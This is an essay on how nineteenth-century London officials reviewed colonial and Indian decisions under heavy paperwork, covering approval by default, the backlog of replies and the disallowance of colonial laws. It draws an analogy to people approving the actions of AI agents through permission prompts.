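# Home offices overwhelmed by colonial correspondence, and human reviewers of AI agents

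## Who reviewed colonial decisions in London, and what they had to read

For most of the nineteenth century Britain governed its overseas territories by letter. Governors and their councils made decisions on the spot and reported them to officials in London, who had to judge those decisions. Most of the letters went to the Colonial Office, for the colonies, or to East India House, the East India Company's headquarters in the City of London, for British India. At both, the number of letters grew faster than the number of people able to judge them. When superiors receive more reports than they can read, it is unclear in what sense they still govern. People who supervise AI agents now face a version of this problem.

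In 1784 Henry Dundas, the minister who took charge of Indian business under William Pitt, proposed to send King George III a copy of every draft letter to India, with every alteration, any correspondence that followed and all the minutes of the Company's Directors. According to a note on the proposal itself, reported in Foster (1917), *The India Board (1784-1858)*, the plan ran for about two years and then stopped, "the papers being found too voluminous". Letters to India went out as before, because the King had no routine part in approving them. The law did require approval from the officials below him.

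### The Colonial Office

In 1794 the government created a third Secretary of State, alongside the Home and Foreign Secretaries, and put him in charge of the war with France. The Home Office kept the colonies until August 1801, when they passed to this Secretary of State for War. *Office-Holders in Modern Britain* (British History Online, 1976) dates the common use of the name "Colonial Office" from that transfer. *Administering the Empire, 1801–1968* (Banton, 2008), a guide to the office's records, uses "War and Colonial Department" for the years until 1854, when the Crimean War led to a separate minister for each half. This report uses "Colonial Office" for the years both before and after 1854.

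The office was small. In 1795 the war secretary had one under-secretary, a chief clerk and five other clerks. When responsibility for the colonies moved to his office, only one official came with it, the Counsel for Colonial Business, a lawyer whose main task was to report on colonial laws. The office had twelve established clerks by the end of 1807, but spending cuts after Napoleon's defeat reduced them to eight in 1816. An 1848 scheme provided for twenty-three clerks in four grades, not counting copyists. From 1825 one of the two under-secretaries kept his post when ministers changed. He was called the permanent under-secretary and was the office's senior official. James Stephen took up the post in 1836.

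Formally, the relationship was between the governor and the Secretary of State, and the office was only the minister's secretariat. Residents of a colony were supposed to write to London through the governor. If a letter arrived directly, the usual practice, Banton says, was to return a copy to the governor and ask for his report. London therefore relied heavily on the governor's own account when reviewing his conduct. Sir Charles Adderley, a junior minister at the office in the later 1860s, concluded that the home government could supervise distant colonies but could judge only on the governor's own information, and that its real powers were to choose a good governor and to dismiss a bad one.

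Henry Hall, who published a history of the office in 1937, thought this picture of ignorance was exaggerated, since every mail brought plenty of information from other sources. Much in the surviving files supports him. The Admiralty, the War Office and the Foreign Office all wrote in about colonial affairs, as did missionary societies, pressure groups and merchants with agents in London. These letters gave officials other accounts to compare with the governor's, but also added to their reading.

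### East India House and the Board of Control

Two bodies in London, one above the other, reviewed decisions made in India. The East India Company had begun as a trading body and become the ruler of a very large territory. Its shareholders, the Proprietors, elected twenty-four Directors, who met as the Court of Directors and formed its executive. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, shows that the elections were mostly a formality. Six Directors stood down each year and the rest made sure they returned the next, so in practice about thirty men held their places for life. East India House had about 150 staff in 1784 and nearly 300 by 1833. This was far more than the Colonial Office had, though many of these men handled cargoes, ships and accounts and never dealt with questions of government.

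Pitt's India Act of August 1784 placed a second body, the Board of Control, over the Directors. It consisted of at most six Privy Councillors, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and one Secretary of State. Under the Act, as quoted in Islam's *Board of Control*, the Board was to "superintend, direct and control" everything that concerned the civil or military government of British India or its revenues. Foster describes the specific powers this gave the Board in practice. It could see all the Company's papers, and no letter to India, except on trade, could leave without its approval. It could also order the Company to draft a letter on a given subject. If the Company failed to do so, or if the matter was urgent, the Board could write the letter itself and have a secret committee of three Directors sign it and send it in the Company's name.

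The Directors kept control of the trade, the drafting of most letters, and the appointment and dismissal of their own servants. The Board could therefore make the Directors praise an official they disapproved of, but it could not stop them from dismissing him. When the Board rewrote a letter, the Directors could protest, a right that an Act of 1793 formally gave them, but they still had to sign it.

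As far as Foster knew, the Directors held out to the end only twice. The first quarrel was over a Major Hart's claims for rice supplied to the army before Seringapatam. The Board wanted to settle on terms that the Directors thought exorbitant, and they argued from 1808 until 1816, when the Court of King's Bench issued a mandamus, an order compelling a body to do its legal duty. The second came in 1832, when the Board altered a draft about the claims of the firm Palmer & Co. against the Nizam of Hyderabad. The Directors then tried to withdraw the draft, arguing that the subject had never been the Board's business. The judges held that the Directors had conceded the point by submitting the draft.

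The Board clearly had final authority. The statute required its approval but did not ensure that anyone read what was being approved, and the Board soon had fewer readers than its name suggests. Dundas chaired thirty-three of its thirty-four meetings in the first half of 1785. The minutes of its meetings stop in June 1816, and from 1841 the royal commission that appointed the Board named only the President.

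### What arrived on the desk

A dispatch was an official letter between a colonial or Indian government and London, numbered and filed. A governor might use one to report a trial, seek approval for spending, forward a petition or defend himself against local critics, usually with supporting papers enclosed. Its length was a poor guide to its importance. Banton mentions a researcher who looked for a major East African famine and found one brief dispatch asking permission to spend money on relief, whereas an official's misconduct often filled many pages. In Indian business, the supporting papers attached to a dispatch from India, or gathered in London to answer one, formed a bundle called a collection. According to the British Library's *Board's Collections*, a catalogue entry for the bundles that went to the Board, each held copies of papers on one subject from the records of the governments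 in India, together with earlier letters about it. The series still fills 2,736 volumes, although a clear-out around 1860 left few of the military, revenue and other non-political bundles. Nearly all of this information was old by the time it reached London. Before the telegraph, a governor's letter could take many weeks to arrive and the answer many more to reach him, so he acted first on anything urgent and reported afterwards. In the early years the papers in an Indian collection might be two or three years older than the dispatch that went with them; later the gap fell to about a year or less.

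The Company's Chairman and his deputy admitted as much in an 1829 letter to Lord Ellenborough, then President of the Board, which Philips prints. They wrote that, except on general policy and cases about individuals, instructions from London rarely reached India in time to be acted on. They still thought the work worth doing, because London's judgment of a government's past decisions would guide its later ones. This is a respectable case for governing through reports, but it holds only if somebody has read the old cases properly. On that point the two men were hardly neutral, since they were defending their own institution to the minister who supervised it.

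### Approval by default

Colonial decisions sometimes stood even though nobody in London had read them. Approval by default means an action stands although no one with authority over it has examined it on its merits. It can happen through a rule, a signature or silence.

A colonial law could be in force before anyone in London had looked at it, and it remained in force unless the Crown cancelled it, which was called disallowance. Colonists therefore lived under the same law whether the lawyer reviewing it found nothing wrong or never got to it.

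A signature differs in that someone with authority does take a positive step, but he takes it on a subordinate's advice and without going into the matter. The Board of Control in its last years was a nearly pure example. An Act of 1833 required one signature besides the President's, and by the 1840s the President had no working colleagues, so a clerk took each important document to another minister who belonged to the Board by virtue of his office. Sir Henry Waterfield told Foster that he had done this himself as a junior clerk, usually going to the Lord Privy Seal. Foster describes the signature as a way of making up the quorum. The Lord Privy Seal is very unlikely to have worked through a collection while the clerk waited.

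If London neither approves nor objects, a governor's decision can stand without any rule or signature to authorize it. He reports that he has suspended an officer or begun a road, gets no reply or only an acknowledgement, and carries on. He may well take this for consent, and after a year or two it is awkward for London to tell him that it was not.

Of these, the signature is the hardest for a historian to interpret. An unexamined law or unanswered letter at least leaves a gap in the file where a decision should be, but a signature on an unread paper looks the same as one given after a week's thought. Counting signatures therefore cannot show how much an office examined. To judge that, a historian needs the notes officials wrote on the papers, the changes they made to drafts, and some idea of how long they had for each paper.

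An act that nobody examined may also have been a good one, and the lack of examination need not mean that the office was overwhelmed. As Secretary of State, Earl Grey told a parliamentary committee in the late 1840s that running the details of colonial administration from London was "absolutely impracticable". Hall called the resulting practice a policy of trust. An official might leave a dispatch alone because he had no time for it or because he thought the governor better placed to decide, and the file could look the same in both cases. Much of the disagreement about how helpless these offices were depends on which explanation one believes.

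### Capacity, approval rate and catch rate

Three measures help in assessing review by more than impressions. Review capacity is the number of cases a reviewer can examine properly in a given time. The approval rate is the share of requests the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops.

Suppose a reviewer can properly examine 40 requests a day, but 100 arrive, 5 of them harmful. She examines 40 at random and approves the other 60 unread. On average, the 40 will include 2 of the harmful requests. If she stops those 2 and nothing else, her approval rate is 98 per cent and her catch rate is 40 per cent. A colleague with time to examine all 100 would stop all 5, for an approval rate of 95 per cent and a catch rate of 100 per cent. Their approval rates differ by only 3 percentage points, although their catch rates differ by 60. A high approval rate by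 itself therefore proves little, because it may mean either that the requests were good or that nobody read them.

Now let the volume double to 200 requests, with 10 harmful ones, while her capacity stays at 40. She still stops 2 on average. Her approval rate rises to 99 per cent and her catch rate falls to 20 per cent. In general, once requests outnumber capacity and she chooses at random:

catch rate = (capacity ÷ number of requests) × share of harmful requests she recognises when she examines them

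The formula assumes that the requests the reviewer reads are chosen at random, but no sensible office works that way. If a clerk goes through the pile first and puts all 5 doubtful requests among the 40 that the reviewer reads, the catch rate on the original 100 returns to 100 per cent without the reviewer working any longer. If the clerk misjudges and leaves all 5 among the other 60, the catch rate drops to zero and the reviewer approves everything. A reviewer short of time depends on whoever sorts the papers, and that person may hold a good part of the real power.

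### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or editing files. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. In its Manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not before reading files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes modes that ask less often, including one in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place and one, meant only for isolated machines, that lets almost everything through. Anthropic explains that the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, so the model cannot waive them. The person at the keyboard is then in something like the position of a Secretary of State, with formal authority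 over every action and limited hours. Two of the routes to approval by default also exist here, since a standing rule can let a whole class of actions run unasked, and a person can click "yes" on a command without having read it. But while a governor who heard nothing from London carried on, an agent that gets no answer to its prompt does not take the action, so the person who wants the work finished has a reason to answer quickly.

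## East India House, 1784 to 1830: how replies fell two years behind

Every reply that East India House sent to India had to be approved in six stages: by the Chairman and his deputy, the President of the Board of Control, the Chairman and deputy again, a committee of Directors, the full Court of Directors, and finally the Board in its official capacity. Martin Moir lists these stages in his introduction to *Writings on India* (1990), which collects writings on Indian government by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a Company official for thirty-five years. Even with so many reviewers, letters may still have been approved by default, because nearly all the reviewers were checking the work of one small drafting office, and by 1807 the replies were two years behind.

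### The path of one reply

James Cosmo Melvill, the Company's Secretary, described the whole procedure to a parliamentary committee in 1852, and Moir's introduction to Mill reproduces his account. A clerk of 1800 would have recognised most of it. The procedure is easiest to follow through a single letter, such as one from the government of Bengal about land revenue.

The letter went first to the Secretary's office. In the early decades the Chairman read it and laid it before the Court. According to Chandra (1932), in *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners*, the Chairman generally read important letters aloud at length, and any Director could call for them afterwards. The Secretary then passed the letter to the department of the Examiner of Indian Correspondence, who was responsible for drafting replies. By 1852 the Secretary's office sent it to the department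 at once. Clerks there wrote an abstract, and in Melvill's time they lithographed the abstract and sent copies to the Chairmen and the committee concerned, so a Director could follow the business without opening the letter.

Next the department gathered the papers needed for an answer. Philips estimates that this took three to six months on average in the 1820s. By 1852 letters arrived with a collection of papers that already included the earlier correspondence, so much of this work had presumably moved to India.

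The Examiner or one of his assistants drafted the answer with the papers in front of him. Before 1830 he usually took letters in the order they had come and answered them paragraph by paragraph, though the Chairmen could tell him to take one out of turn. The Chairmen then compared his draft with the collection. In 1852 they initialled the draft when it satisfied them, which authorised sending it to the President of the Board.

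At this point the draft was still unofficial. Pitt's Act gave the Board fourteen days to return a draft, and the Board had to explain any alteration in a formal letter signed by at least three members. Foster describes how this soon proved unworkable, when several long drafts reached men with other pressing duties at about the same time. Henry Dundas got round the difficulty with the "previous communication", an unofficial draft that East India House sent to the Board so that the two sides could settle their differences before the fourteen days began. The Board's clerks examined and revised it for the President, who in the early period went over it with the Chairmen in private, usually on good terms. The two offices kept the practice after Parliament extended the limit to two months in 1813, and used it until the Board ended in 1858. It suited everybody, but it meant that the Board did most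 of its real reviewing before any legal time limit applied.

Once the Chairmen had accepted or rejected the President's changes, the reply became an official draft. In 1852 a draft generally spent a week with the committee and about another week before the Court, while Directors read it and, if they chose, the papers behind it. A Director who disagreed with the majority could record a dissent, which went to the Board with the draft. Until 1834 the Committee of Correspondence, made up of the Chairmen and the nine most senior of the other Directors, revised all the drafts. A Director waited about twelve years for a place on it, and as Philips points out, anything he had learned as an official in India was probably out of date by then. In 1834 the Company replaced this committee with three, each covering a group of subjects, and chose their members for their knowledge.

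The Board then saw the reply a second time and seldom altered it, because it had already settled most points. If the Board made no changes, clerks copied the reply, at least thirteen Directors signed it, and it left for India. If the Board did make changes, the Directors either accepted them or sent back a written protest and waited for a final answer.

Those thirteen signatures are weak evidence that thirteen men had studied the letter. The Court met at least once a week, often three times, and normally voted on forty or fifty points at a meeting. If a meeting lasted as long as a clerk's working day, from ten until four, the Directors had seven to nine minutes for each point, including the time they spent hearing the letters from India.

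Philips found that East India House rarely took less than six months to prepare the collection and the previous communication, and that the Board usually kept the previous communication for another three or four months. The committee and the Court added a few weeks, and the Board's official review added up to two months. With a voyage of four or five months each way round the Cape, the whole exchange comes to about eighteen to twenty-three months. (Chandra allows about six months for each voyage, which would add a little.) This is still less than the two and a half years that Philips gives as the usual time for an exchange before 1830. Either drafting often took far longer than six months, or letters lay for months before anybody began to answer them.

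### How much the paper grew

The obvious explanation is that there was too much to answer, and every measure of the paperwork does show steep growth.

| Measure, from Philips | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folio pages of dispatches received and sent | 4,688 (1793) | 11,218 (1812) | 2.4 times |
| Folio volumes received from India | 778 (1813–14) | 1,618 (1823–24) | 2.1 times |
| Folio pages of collections sent to the Board | 41,185 (1812–13) | 92,252 (1825–26) | 2.2 times |

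Philips writes that the correspondence "trebled" between 1793 and 1812, though his own page counts show it grew 2.4 times, and that it had doubled again by 1830. The load in 1830 was therefore a little under five times that of 1793, not six times as his wording implies. He attributes the growth mainly to the Company's conquests and to officials' closer attention to administration, and he adds that much of what arrived was "undoubtedly trash". The staff grew far more slowly. Between 1803 and 1833, East India House went from 200 officers to 291 and the Board from 23 clerks to 31.

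The number of replies is less certain because Philips gives conflicting figures. In his chapter on the 1820s, he counts 3,958 drafts sent to the Board between 1793 and 1813 and 7,978 between 1814 and 1830, a rise from about 190 a year to about 470. But an earlier footnote gives 7,978 as the total for 1793 to 1830. If the footnote is right, only 4,020 drafts belong to the later years, or about 240 a year. The number of replies would then have grown by about a quarter while the papers behind them more than doubled, so each reply would have taken much more work. This would fit the experience of Lord Ellenborough, President from 1828, who found he had to spend days reading before he understood any Indian subject.

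When Ellenborough took office, the Board was probably receiving about 300 folio pages of collections each working day. Philips gives 300 as the weekly rate, but 92,252 pages a year is nearly 1,800 a week, so "weekly" looks like a slip for "daily". At two minutes a page, a President who wanted to check every draft against its papers would have had to read for ten hours a day.

### Samuel Johnson's desk

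The Board and the Directors could divide the reading among themselves, but until 1804 one man, the Examiner Samuel Johnson (not the lexicographer), drafted almost every reply on the government of India. With five clerks under him, he answered the letters on political, public, revenue, judicial and military business. He was also clerk to the Secret Committee, the small group of Directors through whom the Board sent its confidential orders. In 1793 the dispatches in both directions came to about fifteen folio pages per working day, which one industrious man could perhaps keep up with. By 1812 they came to about thirty-six, not counting the collections.

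Even so, the earliest arrears seem to have begun with Dundas. Philips dates them to 1791 and attributes them to Dundas being too busy to keep up with the correspondence.

In 1813 Johnson told a committee of the Company's Proprietors that he drew up all the political replies "without any particular direction of the Committee of Correspondence". He said the Chairmen might give him some directions on an important point, but rarely did. His colleagues gave different accounts. James Salmond, who by then ran the military correspondence, said he always consulted the Chairmen if there was any advantage in doing so. James Cobb, of the Secretary's department, said that the Chairmen, and sometimes other Directors, generally suggested the leading ideas on important points. Several Chairmen testified that they had personally supervised the preparation of dispatches, which Philips takes as confirming Cobb's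 account.

However, the Chairmen were vouching for their own diligence, and Johnson was the only one of these witnesses who wrote the political letters. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because Johnson was talking about instructions before he wrote and did not deny that the Chairmen read the result. If it worked that way, the senior men saw his finished answer with a bundle of papers that his own department had selected. They could change what they disliked, but they would have had to notice for themselves anything he left out. By 1852 the procedure was different, at least officially. Melvill told Parliament that the drafting officer took instructions from the Chairmen before writing, in every case that was more than routine.

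### Counting the arrears

In 1804 the Directors divided Johnson's work by subject because the wars and annexations of Lord Wellesley, the Governor-General, had produced so much correspondence. Johnson kept the political letters. One senior clerk, Robert Hudson, took revenue and judicial business, and another, Thomas Adams, took the miscellaneous public business. The military letters went to the Auditor, although his department otherwise dealt with foreign and commercial matters. Arrears still built up, and the military ones were the worst.

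Robert Dundas, Henry's son, became President of the Board in 1807 and had his senior clerks count the backlog. On 30 September that year they found 9,868 unanswered paragraphs in about 150 letters. A year later there were 13,137 in about 190 letters. The average letter had nearly seventy paragraphs, and since the office answered paragraph by paragraph, a single letter could occupy it for a long time.

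Charles Grant, who then held one of the two chairs, disputed the figures. He argued that September was the wrong month to count because the season of correspondence ended in April. He also pointed out that 1,624 of the paragraphs concerned trivial matters. He calculated the arrears on 3 March 1809 at 7,370 paragraphs, which is still more than a hundred letters of ordinary length. Replies drafted over the winter may explain the drop as much as the fairer date does.

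Grant blamed Wellesley's activities and the Company's failure to take on more staff. He was right about Wellesley, but the staffing failure reflected on Grant too, since he had been Chairman or Deputy Chairman every year since 1804. Philips thinks that Grant and his colleague Parry were too distracted to deal with the arrears, because the Directors were quarrelling over whether Christian missionaries had provoked the mutiny of Indian soldiers at Vellore. Grant was also slow by temperament. His fellow Director Sweny Toone, an opponent in that quarrel, complained that Grant paused over every point, and said he had often told him it was better to do wrong than not to decide. The amount of paper did grow, but men who had seen the growth coming still took five years to respond properly.

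### Drafters from outside

The Directors finally acted in 1809, on Dundas's advice. They made Salmond, a former Bengal officer, Military Secretary. They also put two outsiders in charge of revenue and judicial business under Johnson: Nathaniel Halhed, a scholar of Oriental languages who had served in Bengal, and William M'Culloch, whose newspaper articles on trade had caught their attention. Hudson moved to supervising the collection of documents. Until then clerks had risen by seniority, and those passed over for the newcomers were resentful.

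Dundas had meanwhile reorganised his own office. In 1807 he regrouped his clerks by subject instead of by province (Bengal, Madras or Bombay), to match East India House. Foster adds that Dundas laid down elaborate rules for making abstracts and listing arrears.

These changes improved the quality of the letters more than their speed. Philips rates the dispatches of these years highly for their style and reasoning. But the military correspondence was still two years behind in 1813, although Salmond had been in charge of it for about four years. Philips calls the changes of 1809 a poor substitute for the complete reorganisation the office needed, and says the office was always struggling to catch up from then on.

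Johnson died in 1817 and M'Culloch succeeded him as Examiner. Halhed and another senior assistant retired soon afterwards, leaving M'Culloch almost alone. In 1819 the Committee of Correspondence reported that drafting required men of great intellectual and literary ability and that none of the existing staff qualified. The Directors then hired three men from outside the office. Edward Strachey, a retired Bengal judge, took the judicial letters. James Mill, who had recently published his *History of British India*, took revenue. Thomas Love Peacock, the novelist, took various other subjects after proving himself with a written survey of Indian land-revenue policies. To placate the clerks, the Directors also promoted one of them, James Harcourt, to a fourth post.

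An office that restricts who may write its letters also limits how fast it can grow. According to Moir's introduction to Mill, the Directors tightened their own restrictions in 1825, when they separated the drafting staff from the ordinary clerks and ruled that length of service alone gave no claim to the higher posts. This probably protected the standard of the replies, but it also kept some two hundred other employees from helping with the backlog.

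### Ellenborough's changes

When Ellenborough came to the Board in September 1828, he found that London was still dealing with events more than two years old. The correspondence had nearly doubled since 1819, but the Directors still had five Examiners. James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, had also been drafting dispatches since joining as a junior clerk in 1823, aged seventeen.

Ellenborough began by summoning the Examiners to the Board to discuss drafts in advance, but he had not asked the Chairmen, and he had to drop the idea when they protested. He then complained formally of the delay and said that a year was long enough to send a dispatch and receive the answer. The Chairmen replied that the Board was as much to blame as they were, since an Act of 1793 allowed it to demand a draft within fourteen days on any subject except commerce. They were willing to give up the previous communication,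 but they considered the collections essential. They said they had not hired more Examiners because qualified people were hard to find and they did not want to increase the cost of the establishment. Ellenborough could hardly object to the second reason. Some months earlier he had warned the Directors that the government would not renew the Company's privileges unless it cut its expenses, and they had responded by cutting the cost of East India House by £9,000 a year.

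Ellenborough proposed that both offices take on staff. He wanted the governments in India to write a separate letter on each subject instead of one enormous general letter, and to put an abstract on the cover so that officials in London could pick out the important ones. He also wanted them to lithograph the records of their proceedings, which would spare the clerks in London from copying them by hand. Finally, he urged the Company to support experiments with steamships by way of the Red Sea, a route he expected to take no more than two months. The Chairmen adopted the steamship proposal and rejected the others, which Ellenborough carried through anyway.

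The clearest evidence of their effect is how long the Board kept each previous communication. The average was over twenty weeks for most of 1828, under Robert Dundas, who had briefly returned to the Board as Lord Melville. It fell to eleven weeks under Ellenborough and six under his successor, a son of the Charles Grant who had disputed the arrears. Philips adds that an exchange of letters could now take less than a year, down from two and a half years. He must mean the quickest cases, since two voyages under sail would have taken eight to ten months.

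Ellenborough's impatience may explain some of the first fall, because he was in office for well over a year before the new system was working properly. Steamships explain none of it, since the regular monthly service came later. There is no sign that the correspondence shrank, and the Board had only four more clerks in 1833 than in 1823. Much of the delay at the Board must therefore have come from how it handled its papers. The Secret Committee's correspondence supports this. It passed between the same two offices and had almost always moved quickly, sometimes with a separate letter for each subject, though there was much less of it.

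### The Court's defence of 1829

The Chairmen's best-known answer to Ellenborough, a letter of August 1829, admitted that orders seldom reached India in time but defended late comment as a guide for later cases. Philips reports that the historian W. P. Morrell suggested the phrasing was James Mill's. If so, Mill was defending the drafting office in which he worked.

The Chairmen regarded delay as a consequence of control. They wrote that if one word could describe the government of India, it was "a Government of checks", and that delay generally grew with the number and efficiency of the checks. Events in India moved fast and few people foresaw them, so the governments there had to act on their own responsibility. They still had to report faithfully what they had done, and the authorities in London examined it carefully and commented on it freely.

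Ellenborough was unconvinced. He replied that long delays turned the discretion of the governments in India into independence and made London's control illusory, because nobody would consult London beforehand if they could not expect an early answer. The Chairmen answered that Parliament had never intended London to manage the details, and that interfering in them might do more harm than allowing too much discretion. Philips sides with the Chairmen, citing the trouble London caused the Viceroys by interfering after the telegraph cable to India was completed in 1870.

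Ellenborough wanted review to influence decisions before officials in India made them, so a reply two years late was useless for his purpose. The Chairmen wanted to correct a government's habits over many years, and a late reply could still do that if the same question was likely to come up again. But if the value of a reply lay in the rule it set for later cases, the office should have begun with the letters that raised a question of principle, and until Ellenborough changed the system, it usually answered letters in the order they arrived.

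## Colonial laws that stood unless London objected, 1791 to 1865

While East India House ran two years behind, a government in India had to guess what London thought of its decisions. A colonial legislature had less to guess about, because the law it worked under set out what happened if London did not respond. An ordinary act stayed in force unless London objected, but a few kinds of measure could not take effect until London approved them.

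### The path of an ordinary act

The Constitutional Act of 1791 gave Upper and Lower Canada their own legislatures. When a bill passed, the governor could assent to it in the King's name, withhold assent, or reserve it for the King's own decision. If he assented, the bill became law, and Section 31 required him to send a copy to a Secretary of State "by the first convenient opportunity" (*Constitutional Act 1791*, The Canadian Encyclopedia). The Crown had two years from the copy's arrival to disallow the act.

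The British North America Act of 1867, which created the Dominion of Canada, kept the two-year limit on disallowing colonial acts. Under section 56, quoted in *The Constitution of Canada*, a late-Victorian textbook, a disallowance annulled an act only from the day the Governor-General announced it. Arthur Berriedale Keith (1912), in *Responsible Government in the Dominions*, lists the same two-year limit for New Zealand, the Australian states, the Cape and Natal, and calls it necessary in the days of slow communications.

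In a Crown colony, such as New Zealand in the 1840s, the governor and a council he appointed made laws called ordinances. Ward (2010), in *Legislation, Repugnancy and the Disallowance of Colonial Laws*, shows that most of these also took effect at once. Formally, the Board of Trade, a committee of the Privy Council, reviewed colonial laws. By the 1830s it no longer did so for every colony, and the Colonial Office did the actual reviewing. A lawyer there read the act and reported on it, and the Secretary of State decided what to do.

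The minister could confirm the act, disallow it, or leave it "to its operation", which meant that he did neither and the act stayed in force. Most New Zealand ordinances were left to their operation. A dispatch of 1859, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Colonial Act Assent Decisions*, deals with three acts in a few lines. The minister had left one to its operation and would have another, which had been reserved, confirmed by order in council. He could not recommend the third, which concerned certificates of Māori land title.

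Officials preferred to leave an act "to its operation" because once the Crown had formally confirmed an act, it had to confirm every later amendment in the same way. Ward takes this explanation from David Swinfen's *Imperial Control of Colonial Legislation* (1970), which he calls the leading study of the subject. Keith notes that London also sometimes left an act alone because it did not want to give even formal approval.

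An act was already in force when London read it, so disallowing it meant undoing a law people relied on. In September 1842 James Stephen, by then the office's senior official, briefed the Secretary of State, Lord Stanley, on a bundle of nineteen ordinances that included New Zealand's Supreme Court Ordinance of 1841. Stanley disallowed the Supreme Court Ordinance and sent his reasons in a dispatch dated 31 January 1843, which reached Wellington in September. He had told the governor, Robert FitzRoy, to wait three months before acting on the disallowance, so that a replacement could be ready. FitzRoy mentioned the disallowance in a speech on 9 January 1844 and four days later assented to a new ordinance, after the old one had been law for about two years.

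A Wellington baker named Lloyd, in custody over a debt of £83 15s, argued that the sheriff holding him had lost his authority when FitzRoy gave his speech. The judge, Henry Chapman, held that a disallowance took effect only on formal public notice, and that the sheriff still had authority. London had no settled view. In 1852 the governor of Mauritius declined to proclaim the disallowance of an ordinance on liquor taxes. Frederic Rogers, who examined colonial laws, thought a proclamation was necessary. Stephen, by then retired, thought the arrival of the dispatch was enough, because otherwise a governor could block a disallowance by ignoring it. The Secretary of State agreed with Stephen.

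### Measures that had to wait

Reservation and disallowance are easy to confuse, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019) points out. A governor who reserved a bill left the decision to London, so there was no law yet to cancel. Under section 32 of the 1791 Act, a reserved bill had no force unless the governor announced the royal assent within two years of receiving the bill. Section 57 of the 1867 Act repeated this rule. Those two years began in the colony and so included the voyages to London and back, whereas the time limit for disallowance began only when the copy of an act reached London, which could no longer disallow the act once that limit expired.

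Ward writes that by 1840 governors generally had orders to reserve measures affecting the Crown's prerogative, marriage, divorce, naturalisation, shipping and certain financial matters. According to Keith's summary, an 1842 Act for Australia also required them to reserve changes to electoral districts, the size of the legislature and the salaries of governors and judges, but exempted temporary laws declared urgent.

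A suspending clause in an act kept it from taking effect until the Crown approved it. This let a governor assent to a bill he would otherwise have had to refuse or reserve. *The Constitution of Canada* describes instructions that barred assent to certain bills unless they contained such a clause, or unless the need was urgent and the bill broke neither English law nor a treaty.

The exception for urgency could defeat the requirement to wait for London's decision. New Zealand's instructions of 1840 barred any ordinance, except one granting money to the government, from taking effect until the Queen's decision was known, but they let the council bring one into effect sooner if waiting would cause "serious injury or inconvenience". With London more than seven months away by letter, a governor would rarely have had trouble making that case.

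In 1856 the governor of South Australia by mistake assented to an Electoral Act that he should have reserved. Keith explains that this undermined the legal standing of the whole parliament elected under the Act, and Westminster had to pass a hurried Act in 1862 to fix this. Doubts remained until the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865.

### A hundred measures and time to read forty

Suppose 100 measures reach London, 5 of them harmful, and the lawyer can read 40, chosen at random. Suppose also that he recognises every harmful measure he reads, and that the minister follows his advice. On average he will read 2 harmful measures and 38 useful ones, leaving 3 harmful and 57 useful ones unread.

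| After two years | Ordinary acts | Reserved bills | Acts with a suspending clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread measures in force | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful measures still in force | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful measures in force until London cancelled them | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful measures in force only after a delay | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Useful measures not in force | 0 | 57 | 57 |

In the last two columns, the 57 reserved bills have lapsed, and the colony must pass them again. The 57 suspended acts are not in force, but London can still bring them into force if the suspending clause sets no deadline.

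With ordinary acts, then, the colony must live with 3 bad laws for good and 2 for a while. With reservation it loses 57 useful laws and waits for 38 more. Reservation is the better rule only if a bad law does more than 19 times as much harm as the lack of a useful one, since 57 divided by 3 is 19. (Comparing the 38 delays with the 2 temporary bad laws gives the same figure.)

Hiring a second lawyer would not change that ratio. If the office could read 80 measures, 1 harmful and 19 useful ones would go unread. More readers would leave fewer measures to the default, but which default is better depends on how common and how damaging bad measures are. If half the bills on some subject were harmful, reserving them would be better if a bad law did more damage than the loss of a good one. This is the case for reserving particular subjects and letting the rest take effect, and a person who gives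 an AI agent standing permission for some kinds of command is making a similar bet.

It also helps if few measures are reserved. *Of the people, by the people, for the people* (Mills, 2006), a thesis on law-making in New South Wales, lists 275 bills passed between 1843 and 1851. The governors assented to 258, reserved 12 and refused 5. At that rate, about 4 in every 100 measures would be reserved, and a lawyer with time to read 40 could read those 4 first and then 36 of the others.

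### James Stephen's reports

From 1813 the lawyer who examined colonial laws for the office was James Stephen, retained at first on commission, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *The Colonial Office and British North America, 1801–50*. He joined the permanent staff in 1825 on a salary of £1,500. He called himself "the single student and Professor in England of my art", by which he meant understanding the constitutions, charters and laws of some forty colonies. If each colony had passed only ten acts a year, he would have had more than one to report on every working day, and some passed many more. *Jamaican Legislation and the Transatlantic Constitution, 1664–1839* (Graham, 2017) describes the growth of Jamaica's lawmaking over that period as exponential.

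Officially, Stephen reported only on whether colonial laws were compatible with English law, not on whether they were wise. The under-secretary, Robert Wilmot-Horton, gave the West Indian planters' lobby this assurance in 1824. The planters had reason to ask, because Stephen had entered the office partly to help abolish slavery. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography calls the assurance "not quite honest", and Stephen later said it was "something of a fiction" to treat his reports as mere legal opinions. The reports covered whatever he thought the Secretary of State ought to notice.

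The legal test more or less forced Stephen into policy. A colonial law was not supposed to be "repugnant to the laws of England", but conditions in the colonies were so different that their laws could hardly avoid departing from England's. Stephen complained in 1832 that nobody had ever settled what the phrase meant. He was franker with Roger Therry, a judge in New South Wales, telling him, "Whatever is tyrannical or very foolish you may safely call 'repugnant etc'." Therry could assume that anything necessary for the comfort and good government of the colony was in harmony with English law. On this reading, a lawyer could not apply the test without deciding whether the law was a good one, and a minister who accepted the legal opinion also accepted the lawyer's judgment on policy.

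Other lawyers could have checked Stephen, but the Colonial Office generally consulted the government's Law Officers only when it wanted a definitive answer on an unclear point, partly because consulting other departments caused delay. The Law Officers at first found little to worry about in the Supreme Court Ordinance. Stephen objected repeatedly and obtained a second opinion, in which they admitted knowing little about how colonial courts were set up. Stanley seems to have followed Stephen.

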